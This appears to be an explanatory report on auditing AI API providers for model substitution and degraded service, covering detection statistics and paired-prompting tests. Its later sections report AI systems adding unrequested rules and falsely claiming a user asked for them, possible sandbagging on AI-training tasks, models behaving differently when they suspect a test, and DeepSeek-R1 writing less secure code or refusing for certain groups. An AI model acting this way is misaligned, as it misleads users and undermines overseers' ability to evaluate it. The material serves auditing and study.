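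Under other conditions, the MMD test can outperform the rank-based test. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared the two on a family of Qwen models, using a single prompt that asks for a random string. With eight answers, the MMD test detected complete substitution with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.726 for the rank-based test. Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based test for a large number of different questions, so its poor result with one question asked eight times is not surprising. An auditor who doesn't need to avoid notice may do better with short repeated prompts.

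Zhu and colleagues also tried their rank-based test and the MMD on a few commercial endpoints. Both methods flagged a Llama model at the hosts Nebius and Novita in more than 90% of runs. For a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the MMD flagged every run, while the rank-based test flagged only 19%. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character one place to the left, so almost nothing lined up with the reference. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD flagged 21% of runs. An auditor should read some of the answers before accusing anyone, since a person would probably have noticed the missing space quickly.

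The rank-based test requires the model's weights and 10,000 locally generated answers to 100 questions, so nobody outside OpenAI can use it on GPT-6 Astra. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider might use the genuine model to answer the questions most likely to expose the substitute.

### When the API returns log-probabilities

An auditor who has the weights can learn more from each answer if the endpoint returns log-probabilities. Two different models may choose the same word, but they will rarely give it exactly the same probability. Cai and colleagues consider comparing log-probabilities the strongest of the software methods they examined, and think it can reveal quantization and small version changes.

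But log-probabilities vary somewhat even when the host is honest. When Cai and colleagues ran the same model with different serving software and on two types of Nvidia chip, the log-probabilities of the first 20 tokens differed somewhat. An auditor has to know how large such differences normally are before calling one suspicious. Many APIs also withhold log-probabilities. In March 2025, Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic provided none, and Together AI gave them only for the chosen token. A provider can block this kind of audit by removing a feature that few customers use. For these reasons, Cai and colleagues doubt that any software test can reliably catch a provider determined to cheat, and they recommend hardware attestation.

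### Unofficial resellers

People who can't buy a model from its developer because of price or location often use resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that sell access through their own accounts and don't document where they send requests. Starting with code published alongside research papers, they found 17 such services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. If a reseller served a different model from the one it named, some of these papers may report results for a model that their authors never tested.

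The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers between September and December 2025. They used a program called LLMmap, which asks a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but gave answers unusually different from its official ones.

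Only six of the 11 endpoints behind the 45.8% figure look like downgrades to a cheaper model. Endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched the small open-weight model GLM-4-9B at two resellers. At the third, the GPT-4o mini endpoint matched a small Qwen model, and the endpoint for DeepSeek's chat model matched a small Gemma model. Two endpoints that claimed to serve DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its ordinary chat model. Of the other five, four matched a larger or newer model than the one named, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and one matched another version of the same DeepSeek model. A reseller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model, so some of these matches may be errors, or the reseller may have mislabelled its models.

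At the two resellers where LLMmap matched the model sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, that model scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 score on a difficult mathematics competition. A model with nine billion parameters would probably score much lower. LLMmap can only match an API to models in its reference set, so the resellers may have been serving a third model whose answers to the test questions resembled GLM-4-9B's.

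Zhang and colleagues checked their methods on six endpoints whose real models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would be expected to fail, so false alarms can't explain all 11 failures. But the check used substitutes that LLMmap was already set up to recognize, so it doesn't show how well LLMmap handles an unfamiliar model. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest samples and missed 18.7% of substitutions. On the real resellers, it found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

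Customers can also get worse answers from the right model, which an identity check alone can miss. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap check at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.8% through Google's API to about 37% through the resellers. On legal questions, it fell by more than 40 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have turned off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three resellers' scores were almost identical, which might also mean that they bought access from the same source.

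A benchmark could also have missed a real substitution. When the researchers ran the Qwen model that one reseller's GPT-4o mini had resembled, it scored 42.9% on hard science questions, close to GPT-4o mini's 44.6%. An auditor who used only those questions would have seen almost no difference. The gap was larger on competition mathematics, where the Qwen model scored 3.3% and GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%.

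Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, and conclude that customers can't protect themselves by paying more. But their sample of 24 endpoints at three resellers could easily have been too small to reveal a moderate relationship. Still, one reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and returned answers that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.

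### Gateways and relays

A gateway gives customers access to many companies' models through one API. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways with 55 questions, each asked five times. They told the models to reason in numbered steps and trained classifiers on features such as the number of steps, the length of the answer and whether it was correct. On official APIs, the classifiers recognised 24 models with few errors.

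For GPT-5, the classifier recognised 97% of the official answers as genuine. One gateway also scored 97%, four scored between 89% and 95%, and the remaining four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. A hidden system prompt or a lower reasoning setting could change the number and length of the steps and cause the classifier to reject many genuine answers, so an auditor cannot conclude from the 48% score that the gateway replaced the model on about half of its requests.

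Lin and colleagues also ran 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference, later changed it, and finally asked the model to recall it. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o passed the check at turn 24 in all five conversations, while the model that one gateway offered as GPT-4o passed only once. The gateway may have been serving GPT-4o mini, which also passed only once through OpenAI's API. Or it may have deleted the early part of the conversation to save money, which a test of single questions would never reveal.

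In the most recent field study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays (their term for such intermediaries) that sold one or both of two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They started with 96 questions and, for each model, chose 25 that the official version answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models got wrong. Choosing questions this way makes a benchmark much more efficient, because each one has a good chance of exposing a substitute. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's accuracy with that of the official API.

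In the first round, Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, so it's suggestive but could be chance. They also didn't choose the relays at random, and they added more cheap ones after a pilot. But some of the losses in accuracy were far too large to be noise. At one relay, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through Anthropic's API.

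Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six relays were flagged in both rounds, but results for others changed. One relay that charged the official price for GPT-6 Astra matched OpenAI's accuracy in the first round but fell about 25 points short in the second. Some of its answers to a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature were correct, while others said the prize had not yet been awarded. This suggests that some requests were going to an older model. The researchers didn't measure how often an unchanged official API would gain or lose a flag, so the smaller changes between rounds may be random variation.

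The input token counts on the bills provided another clue. For one question, OpenAI's API reported 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. Five relays reported at least 4,000 extra tokens for some requests, and all five were among the six that the accuracy test flagged both times. The relays may have been adding a long system prompt, although they could also have been inflating the count. Added instructions might explain some of the wrong answers even if the relays served the model they named. In an early pilot, Claude Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the researchers removed one of their own instructions about refusing. A customer can compare token counts by sending the same request to the relay and the official API.

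## What if only some requests are degraded, or honest providers differ?

A provider can save money by sending just one request in ten to a cheaper model, so most of the answers an auditor collects are genuine. Honest providers also run the same model with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and software, so their answers differ from any single reference. A test sensitive enough to detect a few answers from the cheaper model may therefore lead an auditor to accuse honest providers, while a more tolerant test may miss the substitution.

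### Diluted evidence

Suppose a provider practises partial substitution, sending a share ε of requests to a substitute. If P is the distribution of the named model's answers and R is that of the substitute's, the auditor is sampling from

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

If a provider substitutes another model on a tenth of requests (ε = 0.1), any average the auditor measures, such as accuracy, shifts only a tenth as much as it would under complete substitution. The number of answers needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many.

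Auditors can do better by looking for individual answers that the named model would almost never give. Suppose the substitute gives such an answer 60% of the time and the named model never does. If 10% of requests go to the substitute, an auditor needs 26 requests for an 80% chance of seeing at least one such answer. If only 1% do, the auditor needs about 270 requests, only ten times as many.

Most of this advantage disappears if the named model sometimes gives such answers too. If it does so 5% of the time, substituting another model for 10% of requests raises the rate to 10.5%, and the auditor needs about 125 requests for the same chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. At 1% substitution, the auditor needs about 10,000. Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove general versions of both results. The number of requests needed grows with 1/ε when the telltale answers are rare enough in honest service,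 and with 1/ε² when they aren't.

Detection also depends on which model is substituted. Wu and colleagues mixed saved answers from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with answers from cheaper models, and ran their 25-question accuracy test on the mixtures. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Opus 5 on 10% of requests, the test flagged 94% of the mixtures. When GPT-6 Luna replaced Astra, it flagged none at 10%, 4% at 25%, and 78% at 50%. A relay could therefore answer a quarter of its Astra requests with Luna and nearly always pass. These detection rates are probably too high, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using the same substitute answers.

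### How much honest hosts differ

Serving software alone can change a model's score by more than many model substitutions would. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on six serving programs. They kept the weights, prompts, numerical precision and type of chip the same, set the temperature to zero and processed one request at a time. On school mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. The model's answers differed between the two programs on 27% of the questions.

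That 16.6-point gap was the largest among 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On the same mathematics problems, the scores of the three Qwen models varied by less than half a point.

Two hidden defaults explain much of the large gap. Ollama added a start token to the prompt even when the researchers set it to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing this token raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. This is a poor setting for mathematics, where solutions have to repeat the same numbers, and turning it off raised the score by 11.7 points.

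Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected such defaults. Some came from prefix caching, in which a server reuses its calculations for the start of a prompt. This changes the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding. Such effects sometimes moved scores by a few points, in no consistent direction, and a provider can't easily remove them without slowing the service.

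*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) tested three models on five serving frameworks. Under default settings, it attributes about 39% of the variability in scores to the framework itself and the rest to random sampling and differences in the frameworks' default settings.

Pape and colleagues ran all their experiments on their own machines, with models of at most 30 billion parameters, so their figures may not hold for commercial hosts. But commercial hosts can differ in even more ways. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists context limits, safety wrappers and quantization among the differences between hosts of the same open-weight model.

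### Testing against a list of honest configurations

If an honest host's answers differ from the reference, collecting more data makes a false accusation more likely. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this with coding agents in *CertClaim*. They ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations drawn from its documentation and common practice, such as with reasoning switched off or a system prompt added. When they compared these honest services with the default configuration alone, they got false alarms in 68.6% of audits. Across six settings with open-weight models, the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when they expanded the audit from one batch of tasks to four.

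Allowing a large enough difference from the reference to pass every honest configuration also let through three altered copies of the model, including a 4-bit copy. Three of the honest configurations differed more from the default than those copies did.

Lu and colleagues instead use a composite null, which covers a list of legitimate configurations. They test the service against each one and reject the provider's claim only if every configuration fails. An honest provider is therefore wrongly accused only if the test rejects the configuration it is actually using, which happens at most 5% of the time. This limit holds for a list of any length, provided that configuration is on it. With all nine configurations on the list, the false-alarm rate fell from 68.6% to 1.4%.

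The drawback is that a substitute passes if it resembles the named model in any listed configuration. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk by combining several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent works through a task and how probable its tokens are, and requiring all of it to match a single configuration, so a substitute fails if its working style matches one configuration and its token probabilities match another.

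This approach also detected partial substitution. When half the traffic went to a substitute, one batch of tasks exposed it in 88% to 100% of audits, depending on the model. When about a quarter did, the range was 71% to 100%. The experiments included closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but the researchers reached these through a commercial gateway, so the results depend on whether the gateway served the right models.

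### API-TAIL, step by step

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines a composite null with a search for individual foreign answers. The auditor needs the named model's weights, but she needs only text from the endpoint. She sends, for example, 200 different prompts once each, then runs every prompt and its answer through her own copy of the model.

For each token in an answer, the copy gives a surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the token's probability. An improbable token has a high surprisal. But some text is hard to predict whoever writes it, so the auditor also calculates the average surprisal that the copy's own choices would have at that point. The difference between the two is the excess surprisal. She adds it up over the answer and divides by its expected spread:

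z = (sum of excess surprisals) / √(sum of their variances).

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and that, at each step, the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. A genuine answer will use the less likely token three times on average. An answer that uses it five times has a z of about 1.2, which is unremarkable, while one that uses it nine times has a z of about 3.7.

The auditor then allows for the host's temperature, because a host that uses a higher temperature than she assumed will produce more improbable tokens in all its answers, which raises nearly all the z scores. She recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to almost zero. Since most of the answers are genuine, a few substituted ones have only a limited effect on this choice. In one experiment, substituting 10% of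 the answers moved the fitted temperature from 0.498 to 0.567.

Next, she counts the answers whose z is still above 3. If z followed a normal distribution, 200 genuine answers would include fewer than one of these on average. In practice, they can include several, especially if the host uses a penalty or a system prompt whose effect no single temperature can reproduce.

To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers with her own copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which cover different temperatures, sampling cutoffs, penalties and precisions, as well as a default system prompt. For each configuration, she simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that about 95% of them do not exceed. She uses the largest of these counts as the threshold and flags an endpoint only if its count is higher. Mei and colleagues got thresholds between 5 and 8.

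With 200 requests and 10% substitution, about 20 answers come from the substitute. If the threshold is 7, the audit succeeds only when at least 8 answers stand out. Suppose genuine answers never stand out. The audit then succeeds about 79% of the time if each substitute answer has a 50% chance of standing out, and about 13% of the time if that chance is 25%.

### How well API-TAIL worked

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and 23 endpoints had rates below 1%. To measure power, they mixed answers from other models' APIs with genuine answers from their own copy. The short answers in the table have at most 30 tokens and were generated with fixed settings, while the long ones have up to 400 tokens and were generated with the provider's default settings.

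| Named model | Substitute for 10% of 200 requests | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
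| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes of scoring on one GPU. The auditor also has to generate answers to set the threshold, but can reuse that threshold for many hosts of the same model.

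Mei and colleagues also report that the rank-based test and Model Equality Testing never detected 10% substitution on short answers when the tests had to allow for the same list of configurations. They adapted both rival tests themselves, so the tests' developers might have got better results.

### What API-TAIL misses

The audit did worst when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, hosted on the developer's own platform. On long answers, it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model answered a quarter of 400 requests. When another company hosted the same release, the audit usually detected it. The developer's default settings may have made the older model's answers look more typical of the new one, though Mei and colleagues don't establish the cause. An old release is an obvious substitute because the developer already runs it and its answers will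 seem familiar to customers.

API-TAIL also doesn't reliably detect compression. Eight endpoints used FP4, a 4-bit number format, and the audit flagged each at most 1.3% of the time on short answers. On long answers, it never flagged the three Qwen endpoints and flagged the five Gemma endpoints at rates from 2% to 53%. Some of the Gemma hosts also ignored the requested temperature or added a system prompt, so compression may not explain all of those flags. Mei and colleagues count some 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations, so passing the audit doesn't mean a customer is getting full precision.

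An honest host can still fail the audit if its configuration isn't on the list. One Qwen host documents that it adds its own system prompt, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. When Mei and colleagues removed penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from at most 3.5% to 26.9% on short answers. An auditor using the shorter list could easily have wrongly accused the developer of substituting another model.

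A longer list of accepted configurations protects honest hosts, but some of those configurations may be bad for customers. API-TAIL's list includes a repetition penalty of 1.10, the same as the Ollama default that lowered a reasoning model's mathematics score by nearly 12 points in Pape and colleagues' experiments. A host could therefore pass the audit with the right weights and still give much worse answers. If the host didn't disclose the penalty, it would be covertly degrading quality without substituting the model.

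Mei and colleagues tested substitution rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. At higher rates, the foreign answers would influence the fitted temperature more, which might make them look less unusual. An auditor should therefore also run one of the tests for complete substitution.

### Choosing the number of requests in advance

An auditor who keeps sending requests until an ordinary test gives a suspicious result will raise too many false alarms. IRIS, a method by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, avoids this by fixing the number of requests before the audit starts. The auditor asks a trusted endpoint and several likely substitutes for random numbers or strings, and trains a classifier to recognise answers that are unusual for the named model, called "tells". She measures how often each model produces tells, calculates how many requests she needs to detect the smallest substitution rate she cares about, and sends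 exactly that many.

The number of tells also provides an estimate of the substitution rate. If tells make up a share *a* of the named model's answers, *q* of the substitute's and *f* of the endpoint's, then

ε ≈ (f − a) / (q − a).

For example, if *a* is 5%, *q* is 60% and *f* is 16%, the provider is substituting about 20% of requests. If the auditor doesn't know which substitute the provider uses, she can set *q* to 100%, its highest possible value. The formula then gives the minimum share of requests being substituted, which is about 12% here.

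Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on mixtures of real answers from 17 models, with 80 requests per audit. IRIS detected substitution in an average of 30% of audits when 10% of requests were substituted, 67% when 20% were, and 85% when 30% were. These averages exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, which a preliminary check had marked as too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3, and a provider might well choose a smaller related model as a substitute.

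The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% but reached 56% for one pair. A stricter calculation reduced the average to 0.65% and the highest rate to 39%. The planned budgets were also often too small. In a test designed for 90% power at a substitution rate of 30%, only 18% of the usable pairs reached that target. The researchers attribute this to small calibration samples of about 33 answers. An auditor can use such a budget as a rough guide, but needs many more reference answers before relying on it.

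IRIS is designed to ignore changes in temperature, which makes it less likely to flag honest hosts. However, when Lu and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.5-27B, it flagged every honest service that had reasoning switched off.

### Making an audit look like ordinary use

A provider that can recognise audit traffic can answer it honestly and degrade the rest. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary prompts and spreading them over time and across several accounts.

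Lu and colleagues measured how much the choice of prompts affects whether an audit can be recognised. They gave a simple text classifier ten examples of past audits and set it to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary requests. It flagged at least 99.6% of new audits made from synthetic programming tasks, but at most 1.1% of those made from real issues in the same software projects as other users' requests, which is about the rate expected by chance. The audits made from real issues still separated honest services from substitutes almost perfectly, although the researchers tested them on only one model.

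Some customers may not need to send any special requests. API-TAIL needs only one answer to each prompt, so a company that keeps its prompts and answers could score a random sample of its normal traffic. It would need the model's weights and a threshold set using similar prompts.

Spreading requests over days or weeks also makes an audit more representative. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that an endpoint can switch machines, numerical formats or routing rules over time, so an audit on a single afternoon may miss a problem that occurs only at busy times. Wu and colleagues also note that a relay may treat accounts differently, so an auditor who uses only one account could get better service than other customers without knowing it.

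But spreading out an audit can make the results harder to interpret. API-TAIL and CertClaim assume that an honest host uses one configuration throughout the audit. If a host moves some of its traffic to different software halfway through, the mixture may match none of the configurations on the list. The auditor should record the time and account for each request, so she can check whether the unusual answers come from one period or one account. Testing each period or account separately also helps, though she will need more requests to get the same statistical power in each test.

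Random sampling works best against a provider that substitutes models to save money. *IMMACULATE* (2026) argues that such a provider gains only if it cheats on a substantial share of requests, so a small random sample is likely to include some of the affected requests. This argument doesn't apply to degradation aimed at a particular topic. For example, a random sample of 200 requests would very probably have missed the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

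## Does the model do worse work for some topics, purposes or people?

To find degradation aimed at one topic, an auditor has to send requests about that topic. But a bad answer proves little by itself, because the topic may be hard. If Claude writes poor code for training a language model, the auditor needs to know how well it would have done the same job for another purpose.

In paired prompting, an auditor sends the same task in versions that differ only in the stated topic, purpose or user, then compares the quality of the work. For example, she could ask for a program that stores passwords, saying in one version that it is for a bakery and in another that it is for a human-rights group. Both need the same program, so if the bakery regularly gets safer code, the wording caused the difference. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights or a trusted copy, because she uses the endpoint's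 work on the harmless version as the reference.

### Keeping everything else the same

The auditor should run the versions in random order, so that a temporary server fault affects them all about equally. Each run needs a fresh session, since a model that remembers the bakery's program might copy it or recognise the test.

The harmless version of the prompt should also contain an added detail. In *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency*, an informal experiment, Claude wrote the same programs under six framings, and reviewers scored the code seeing only the labels A to F. On the task with the clearest effect, Claude Opus averaged 8.25 with nothing added and 7.31 when the prompt mentioned a deadline. But it also scored lower under the other four framings, including 7.94 when the prompt offered plenty of time. With only four programs per framing, the smaller gaps may be noise. Still, an auditor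 who compares a sensitive prompt with a bare one can't tell whether the subject made the difference or any extra text would have.

Graders should not know which version they are marking. In a small developer test called *cross-agent-review*, Claude reviewed code with planted bugs. It rated nine out of ten bugs critical when the tester hid the framing that came with the code, but only six or seven out of ten when it could read the framing. The auditor should therefore strip telltale names and comments from the code before anyone grades it. Results that a program can check, such as whether the code passes hidden tests, are better still.

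Auditors need to count refusals separately. If a model refuses half of the requests in one version and answers the rest well, comparing only the answers will show no difference.

### Security flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code

The security company CrowdStrike ran a large experiment of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the company combined 50 programming tasks, in areas such as databases and cryptography, with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, or 250 for each description. Another language model then scored the security of the code.

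With no description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code after mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these refusals, the model planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then gave a one-line apology instead of the code.

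CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own service can't explain the results. The flaw must be in the weights, and any company that hosts R1 will pass it on to customers. Because such a company serves the model it names, it could pass every test for model substitution and still give some customers less secure code.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. CrowdStrike suggests that these associations then affected the code R1 wrote, which would be an instance of emergent misalignment. This happens when training a model on one narrow matter makes it behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the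 cause.

The figure for Tibet is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the description differs from the plain prompt in both the place and the type of software. Code for industrial control systems may be less secure wherever the customer is. A fairer comparison would be with an industrial control system in the United States, or one with no place named. CrowdStrike includes both in its list of descriptions but uses neither in its headline comparison.

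Chance is another possible explanation. If each rate comes from 250 programs, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.03. Among 120 comparisons with the plain prompt, chance would produce three or four results that strong. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects but doesn't name its test or mention a correction for the number of comparisons. It could probably get much stronger evidence by combining its results for Tibet. The list seems to pair Tibet with 12 types of customer, which would give 3,000 programs. An average gap of eight points across them would be about seven standard errors.

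Grading errors probably matter less. The language model that graded the programs identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, judged against 85 programs that a person marked. If it erred equally often in both directions, its mistakes would shrink a true gap of ten points to about eight. They could create a false gap only if the grader made different mistakes for different customers. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the grader could see the description.

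In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in, and every repetition of the request produced severe flaws. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws. However, CrowdStrike gives no failure rate for the football site, and the two requests may have differed in more than the name of the group.

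### Users described as less educated or foreign

The quality of a model's work can also depend on who is asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2024) found that every model tested did somewhat worse for users with less formal education or weaker English, and that the drop was largest for users with both. For users from outside the United States, the drop was much smaller if they had more formal education. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

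This difference in accuracy may be unintentional. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this can reward models for giving less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. They also say the pattern resembles human prejudice against non-native speakers. The models they tested are long out of date, so the study gives stronger evidence that such a difference can arise than that it exists in today's models.

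A model should sometimes answer users differently, just as a good teacher gives a beginner a simpler explanation. A grader might wrongly mark the simpler answer down for lacking detail. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking factual questions with one right answer, because that answer doesn't depend on the user's education.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the failure rate is 20% under one framing and 27% under another, roughly the gap that CrowdStrike reported. With independent samples, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 80% power, the number of prompts needed for each framing is

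n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With these rates, n is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.197) / 0.0049, or 572. A slightly more exact formula gives 575. With 250 prompts per framing, as in CrowdStrike's experiment, the power would be only about 46%.

The auditor can often use fewer tasks by giving each one under both framings and applying McNemar's test. If 15% of tasks get different results under the two framings, she needs about 240 tasks to detect a seven-point gap in either direction. But pairing helps only if some tasks are reliably harder than others. If every task were equally hard, about 36% would get different results by chance, and she would need about 580 tasks, as many as without pairing.

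An auditor could also choose tasks that the model almost never fails under the harmless framing. She would then need only about 160 prompts per framing to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 9% one, even without pairing the prompts. But a mildly weakened model may still solve easy tasks.

These numbers hold only if the prompts trigger the degraded behaviour. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a sample of 1,000 random requests would have had about a 74% chance (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing them. Even if the sample had included one affected answer, nobody could have distinguished it from an ordinary bad one. If the limits had raised the failure rate on affected requests from 20% to 27%, the overall failure rate would have risen by about 0.002 percentage points. Detecting that rise from random samples would take nearly six billion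 requests before the change and as many after it.

The auditor's prompts must therefore be on the suspected topic, although she may not know exactly where it begins. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) describes the border between frontier language-model development and other AI research as very blurry. Its author and friends, who work on AI safety, couldn't tell whether their own projects would trigger the limits. If only half of the auditor's prompts trigger the weakening, the gap in the example shrinks to 3.5 points and she needs about 2,200 prompts per framing. A small pilot on several neighbouring topics can help her choose which to test, as long as she uses new prompts for the main test.

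### A paired test of Claude Opus 5.5

By early December 2026, nobody seemed to have published a paired-prompting test of Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.2. The hidden limits on Fable 5 lasted only about two days, so there was little time to test them, and nobody can test them now. The closest available experiment is *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), a preliminary study using Claude Opus 5.5, posted on Xinya Du's website.

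The researchers ran 295 Claude Code sessions with three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task. The second added that the code would become training data for a new language model, and the third also said that no human would review it. One task was to write correct GPU kernels that ran faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a programming library. The other was to find a planted bug in code that trains a small language model.

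On the first eight kernel problems, the success rate fell from 92% with nothing added to 69% with the full framing. In a rerun on 36 new problems, the gap shrank to 7%, with a confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) points out that the version with only the training-data sentence did worse in this rerun than the full framing, which is odd if stronger hints should cause more degradation. Claude found the right fix for the planted bug in all 81 sessions. That makes deliberate sabotage of this task unlikely, but the task was too easy to reveal much about smaller differences in quality.

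The increase in effort was more consistent. Claude took 19% more turns to fix the bug under the full framing, although the median time barely changed. In the first kernel experiment, 39% of sessions under the full framing hit the 20-minute limit, compared with 5% of sessions with nothing added, so some of the apparent loss of quality may have come from the time limit. Five of seven interrupted sessions that had saved a kernel had produced one that passed.

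The researchers argue that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, doesn't usually look like this, because "the sessions do more work, not less" (quoted in the Japanese news site らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証*, 2026). But extra work is weak evidence of good faith, since a saboteur could also waste time and computing power. The researchers also suggest that Claude spent longer checking its work, which seems more likely and could be confirmed from session logs.

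The framing may also have changed the task, because a conscientious programmer has good reason to check code more carefully if nobody else will review it. The experiment didn't include a version that mentioned the lack of review without mentioning AI, so it can't show whether Claude would have been just as careful with a bakery's website that nobody would review.

Claude may also have recognised the test. In the first kernel experiment, comments in the checking script revealed the study's purpose. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 36% of its audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% of those for Mythos 5.2. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test could miss real degradation. If one framing looks more like a test than the other, the model's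 suspicion could also create a difference that ordinary users would never see.

### Caution and initiative can look like sabotage

Developers now build models to make many decisions without asking. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that users see these decisions as initiative when they agree with them and as incompetence or sabotage when they don't. When he ran unusual experiments with Claude, a passing remark could lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without telling him. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and largely fixed it by telling the model to change one thing at a time.

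Some of the November accusations could have this explanation. 新浪科技's *马斯克发声！1100 万人围观 Claude「投毒」罗生门* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that Claude added a rule to the founder Matt Mireles's project, requiring training to stop at 11 every night, and claimed that he had asked for it. When he challenged it, Claude said it had made the rule up. Both the rule and the false attribution are faults, but one project can't show whether Claude does this more often in AI research than in other work.

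A useful comparison includes a subject that invites caution but is unrelated to AI development, and at least one model from another company. If Claude invents as many rules for hospital software as it does for AI research, or if other companies' models invent as many as Claude does, it is much less likely that Claude has a special trigger for AI research.

### When the trigger is the account

A provider could also use account information to choose which customers get worse answers. If that choice depended on a customer's name or past requests, an auditor with a new account might never see the worse answers.

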